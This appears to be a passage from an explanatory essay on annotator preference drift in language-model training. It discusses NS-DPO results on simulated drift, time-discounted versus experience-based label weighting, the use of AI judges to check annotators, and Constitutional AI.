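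NS-DPO was tested on simulated drift. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the early pairs and another labelled the later ones. In a second experiment, the labels moved gradually from American opinions on global issues to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. On the opinion data, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. After a sudden change late in the data, its advantage reached 20 percentage points. When preferences had not changed, it did as well as ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change by itself, did not help much.

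In each simulation, the final preferences were correct by definition. That assumption makes sense if users' tastes have changed, but if annotators had drifted away from users, discounting older labels would move the learned preferences further from what users want. Suppose a workforce chooses the long Berlin Wall response 40.1% of the time for 50 weeks and 59.9% for the next 50, with the same number of labels each week. Equal weights give a tie. With $\gamma=0.95$ and weekly steps, the last 50 weeks receive 93% of the weight, and the long response wins 58.5% of the weighted comparisons.

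A company worried about bad habits could discount labels by the annotator's experience instead of by date, so that an annotator's ten-thousandth label counts for less than their hundredth. This would preserve the weight of newcomers' recent labels, which matter because they concern the latest chatbot's responses. It would also give less weight to labels that veterans had learned to make better, as an exposure limit would.

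### Replacing or checking annotators with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired. Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI judgements worked about as well as training on human ones, or better. An AI judge also stays the same from month to month if the company keeps the same version and instructions, so the company can compare annotators against it to check whether their standards are drifting.

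A steady judge can still be wrong. If its training rewarded longer responses, it may favour them in every batch. In the small dataset, a judge that always chose the longer response would agree with each veteran on 14 of 18 pairs and with each newcomer on nine. A company that used it to check quality would keep the veterans and question the newcomers, although the newcomers were more accurate. The judge might have learned its preference from earlier veterans, and the check would then only confirm the veterans' habit. Using several judges helps little if they learned from similar labels.

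AI judges are safer for narrow questions with checkable answers. A program can subtract 1961 from 1989 and flag the long response before an annotator chooses. The company could also test the judge on the same fact-checked anchors as its annotators and use it only for the kinds of question it handles well. When the judge and an annotator disagree, sending the pair of responses to another person preserves more information than replacing the annotator's label with the judge's.

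Someone has to specify what an AI judge should value on questions of taste. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by written principles, which usually come from the designers. Coyne argues that these principles carry the designers' preferences, and that the model's interpretation of them draws on its training text. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people writes the principles instead. They could do so without first judging thousands of responses, so the work would be less likely to change their taste. The model that applies their principles could still favour longer responses.
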